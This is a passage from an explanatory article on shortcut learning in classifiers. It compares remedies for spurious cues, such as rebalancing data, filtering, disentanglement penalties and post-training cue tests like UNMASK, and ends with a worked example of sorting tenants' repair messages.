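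Whether a model uses the cue also depends on how it is trained. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) analyses training as a competition in which each example strengthens either the part of the network that handles the core feature or the part that handles the shortcut. Assuming that these two parts exist and are separate, the paper shows that features explaining more of the variance have an early advantage. Which part wins in the long run depends on how many examples go into each training step. Using the whole dataset at every step favours the shortcut, while small random batches favour the core feature.

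Their experiments on a two-class version of Colored MNIST agree with this. The network learned the colour quickly, and the digit's shape became dominant only later. Smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour, and adding random noise to the images increased it. Neither change affects the recorded colours or the labels, so a screen would give colour the same score in each case.

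## What should be done with a cue that scores high?

High-ranking cues include shortcuts but also much of what a model needs, so neither deleting nor keeping all of them is a good solution. There are several other options, each with a drawback.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cue | It belongs to the task, or its association will hold in use | Errors in use if that judgement is wrong |
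| Remove or mask it | The task doesn't need it | Lost information, and other cues may still reveal it |
| Transform it | Only part of it is suspect, like the starting value of a sequence number | Somebody has to know which part |
| Rebalance the data | Enough examples go against the association | Less effective data, and other cues remain |
| Collect more data | People can find or create examples that break the association | Time, money and possibly new accidents of collection |
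| Train as planned, then test | Nobody can tell in advance whether the cue matters | Possibly a second round of training |

### How rebalancing works

Rebalancing makes a cue Z and the label Y independent, for instance by giving each example the weight

w = P(y) P(z) / P(y,z)

In the 1,000 X-rays, a metal token agrees with the diagnosis 90% of the time. Each of the 900 X-rays that fit this pattern gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and each of the 100 exceptions gets 0.25/0.05, or 5. The four combinations of token and diagnosis then have equal total weight, and the token's score falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

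Weighting reduces precision, so a weighted average over these pictures is only about as precise as an ordinary average over 360. Discarding pictures until each combination has 50 would leave just 200. If the dataset had no pictures of pneumonia patients without a token, weighting could not help, and somebody would have to collect some.

### The dispute over balancing

Gardner and colleagues want language-understanding datasets in which no single word predicts the label. One way to build them is to have people make small edits to existing texts and label the results again. Under strong independence assumptions, the edited texts are free of the original bias if the edits change the label about half the time.

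This worked for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs. The median word there had a 43% chance that the edit had changed the label, and almost no word in the edited questions was significantly associated with an answer. In film reviews from IMDb, the edits changed every label, and the edited reviews had as many predictive words as the originals. (That comparison looks at the edited reviews alone. Combining each with its original would balance every word the editor had left in place, though not the words the editor had replaced.)

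Another option is to filter the dataset. A subset of SNLI that an earlier method had classified as ambiguous contained far fewer predictive words than a random sample of the same size. But the word "nobody" occurs almost only in contradictions, so a filter could remove nearly every example that contains it.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that such balancing can leave shortcuts in place and, if taken further, can remove the signal a model needs. Suppose a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so all four score zero. A model can still memorise the pairs, and because it has learned that "very good" is positive, it may misjudge "not very good". Balancing pairs of words too, for instance by adding a negative example of "very good", would prevent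 this but leave nothing to learn. More generally, a dataset that balances every combination of words up to the length of its longest text contains no usable signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing could remove all the shortcuts but keep enough signal.

They also doubt that such a level is desirable. Readers constantly rely on defaults, for example that people are happy to receive a gift or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. These defaults sometimes fail, but a model needs them when a text doesn't say otherwise.

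Their other evidence is that newer models do well even on datasets whose makers filtered out easy examples. Early models got 47% on HellaSwag, one such dataset, and later ones reached 93%. This could mean that larger models find subtler shortcuts, but it could also mean that they are better at the task.

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation, and they favour it for social biases, where a default assumption is unwelcome. In other cases, they prefer three alternatives to balancing: adding examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, relying on fewer training examples, and letting models abstain. When they gave a sentiment classifier a sentence stating only that a film had greatly surprised the writer by turning out differently than expected, it labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence.

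The argument about pairs shows that balancing single words isn't enough. The argument that balancing destroys the signal applies to balancing every combination, which Gardner and colleagues don't ask for. With a single flagged cue, neither problem arises, and the dataset's builders have to decide whether that association is worth breaking.

Eisenstein recommends concentrating on cues like "pizza" in a restaurant review, which predict the label but don't affect it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* reaches a similar conclusion about remedies. In unbiased data, a director's name would be unrelated to a film review's sentiment, so balancing the dataset restores that independence. Negation, however, would still be related to the label. Balancing it doesn't make a model equally accurate with and without negation, and removing it from the model's internal representation significantly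 hurts performance.

### When balancing one cue fails

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tested the remedy on several tasks with planted cues. In the basic version, networks had to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, and the color of the noise at the top of each image, red or blue, was associated with the answer. The table shows accuracy on test data without that association.

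| Task | Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with coloured noise | Original | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits with coloured noise | Balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Digits with a second planted cue | Balanced on the first cue only | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits whose noise colour also depends on the label | Balanced | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Helpfulness of reviews | Equal classes only | 55.8% | 9.2% |
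| Helpfulness of reviews | Balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% |

Balancing worked well in the basic version. In the third row, a green cross in one corner also predicted the label, and balancing the noise did not change that. In the fourth row, the researchers balanced a hidden yes/no factor, but the noise had one colour if either the factor or the label was "yes" and the other colour if both were "no". The colour carries about 0.31 bits of information about the label even when the factor carries none. The same could happen when someone balances a metadata column but the visible trace in the image also depends on the label.

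The cue in the review task was artificial word endings. On data where the endings were not associated with the label, the balanced model was slightly better. Schrouff and colleagues report a large loss in performance because accuracy on the training distribution was 65.8% without balancing and 57.4% with it, but the 65.8% was measured on data in which the endings still helped.

A different experiment by Schrouff and colleagues gives better evidence that balancing can make models worse. When they added a penalty for dependence between predictions and the cue, models trained on the original reviews did better than models trained on balanced ones. The text determines the label in this task, so selecting examples by label can create a new association between the cue and the relevant content, much as hospital admission linked broken legs to pneumonia. Schrouff and colleagues therefore advise against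 balancing a dataset without first considering what causes what.

### Training methods for a known cue

One can also train the model to keep a known cue separate from the evidence it uses for the task, instead of changing the data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares several such methods. Most split a network's internal representation into two parts, one that predicts the diagnosis and one that predicts the cue, and penalise statistical dependence between them.

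The chest X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the cue was the patient's sex. The eye-scan task was to detect deposits called drusen, and the cue was an artificial image filter. In the training data, cue and diagnosis agreed 95% of the time. The table shows the AUC on test data with that association reversed, and how accurately a simple classifier could read the cue from the part meant for the diagnosis (50% is chance).

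| Method | X-rays: AUC | X-rays: cue readable | Eye scans: AUC | Eye scans: cue readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Distance correlation penalty | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| Mutual information penalty (MINE) | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |

Rebalancing alone brought most of the improvement. On the X-rays, it did about as well as the best methods even though the patient's sex was still partly readable, so a readable cue needn't do much harm. On the eye scans, combining rebalancing with distance correlation worked better and varied less between runs.

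The distance correlation penalty needed rebalancing to work well, perhaps because it otherwise conflicts with accuracy. If the cue and diagnosis agree 95% of the time, accurate predictions of the two share about 0.71 bits, so penalizing dependence also penalizes accuracy. Rebalancing removes this conflict. MINE did well without rebalancing but took 52 minutes on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

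These methods aren't worth using for every flagged cue. In a third task, with handwritten digits and line thickness as the cue, none of them helped substantially until the agreement between cue and label exceeded 85%, although a cue with 85% agreement carries 0.39 bits and would rank high in many screens. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at lower levels of agreement. All the experiments dealt with a single cue recorded for every training image, and Müller and Berens warn that suppressing one shortcut may lead a model to use another.

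### Confirming a suspicion after training

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the last option in the first table for text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For MultiNLI, it proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172, from which the researchers selected ten whose association with a label was significant in two separate parts of the data. Up to this point, the method is a screen that uses odds ratios instead of mutual information.

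Two tests of the trained classifier follow:

1. Take examples that contain the cue but have a different label from the one it usually goes with. Check whether the classifier predicts the usual label more often than it does for examples without the cue.
2. Let a language model remove the cue with as few changes as possible, and let another check that the correct label is still the same. The cue counts as used if the predicted probability of its usual label falls significantly, by more than three percentage points on average.

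All ten cues passed the first test on both classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. Nine passed the second on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The largest effect came from the premise and hypothesis sharing more than two words. Removing that overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15 points.

The cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, was a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. The test didn't confirm that either classifier used it, and Ravuru and Srivastava present this as evidence that a strong association doesn't guarantee use. The evidence is weak, because there were only 27 usable pairs and the average drop of 7.4 points was larger than for two cues that the test did confirm on BERT. A better example is a word like "there" or "is" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, which had an odds ratio of 5.4 and 78 pairs. BERT used this cue, but it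 had practically no effect on RoBERTa.

For sentiment classification, the test confirmed none of the five cues it could examine on one dataset and none of eight on another. All were groups of sentiment words such as "superb" or "terrible". The classifier may still use these words, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment and so other words still conveyed it. Erasing the directions for these cues from the classifier's internal representation lowered its accuracy on IMDb from 92% to 72%.

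Confirming a cue also does not show that it is spurious. In a dataset of toxic online comments, the test confirmed all ten cues, and the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot", which are surely relevant to toxicity.

A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 edits kept the correct label, and a full run on MultiNLI cost about $9.54. But the edits often removed several cues at once, so the measured effect may overstate the influence of each one. The method also can't find cues that are hard to express in code, such as topic or style.

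Knowing the cues did help with retraining. The best method raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points on HANS, a test set in which word overlap is misleading. On the toxic comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as an earlier result that used hand-labelled groups.

The right test also depends on the type of cue. Removing a "not" should often change the prediction, so for cues such as negation and word overlap, *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* suggests keeping the cue and changing the rest of the text so that the label changes. The result then depends on what else in the text changes. On pairs with high overlap but no entailment, a larger RoBERTa model was right 56.2% of the time on HANS and 93.6% on examples from MultiNLI. HANS contains sentence structures that are rare in MultiNLI, so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the difference.

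### Four flagged cues in one dataset

Suppose a housing association wants a classifier to sort tenants' messages into urgant and routine repairs. It has 10,000 old messages, 5,000 from each of two estates, and half of the total are urgent. A screen flags four cues. Each agrees with the label 80% of the time, so each scores 0.28 bits and they tie in the ranking.

The first cue is the phrase "engineer booked" at the end of a message. The log shows that staff add it after deciding how urgent a repair is, so it won't be there when the classifier runs. The team therefore deletes all staff notes.

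The second cue is a group of words such as "gas", "smoke" and "leak". The association's rules define a suspected gas leak as urgent, so these words are relevant to the task and the team keeps them. But a message that contains them isn't always urgent, since a tenant may write "thanks for fixing the leak, now the door sticks". The team adds a few hundred messages like this to the test set.

The third cue is the estate, which the classifier could recognise from street names. In the dataset, 80% of the messages from Northfield are urgent, compared with 20% from Southfield. The difference comes from how the two offices exported their messages. Southfield sent a random sample, while Northfield sent all 4,000 urgent messages but only 1,000 of its 16,000 routine ones. Adding the missing 15,000 makes 20% of the messages urgent at both estates, and the estate's score drops to zero. If Northfield had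 deleted them, the team could instead give each of the 1,000 routine messages it sent a weight of 16, provided the office had picked those 1,000 at random. Either way, the team has to run the screen again, because the other cues' scores will have changed too.

The fourth is length, since urgent messages tend to be short. Nobody knows whether a classifier would use length, and the team can't simply delete it, so the team trains the classifier and looks at routine messages. The classifier wrongly calls 12% of the short ones urgent but 5% of the long ones, so it appears to rely on length. The team then adds polite filler to 400 short routine messages. The predicted probability of "urgent" falls by 0.4 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.1. Length itself has little effect, so the team reads the misclassified short messages to find out what else they have in common.
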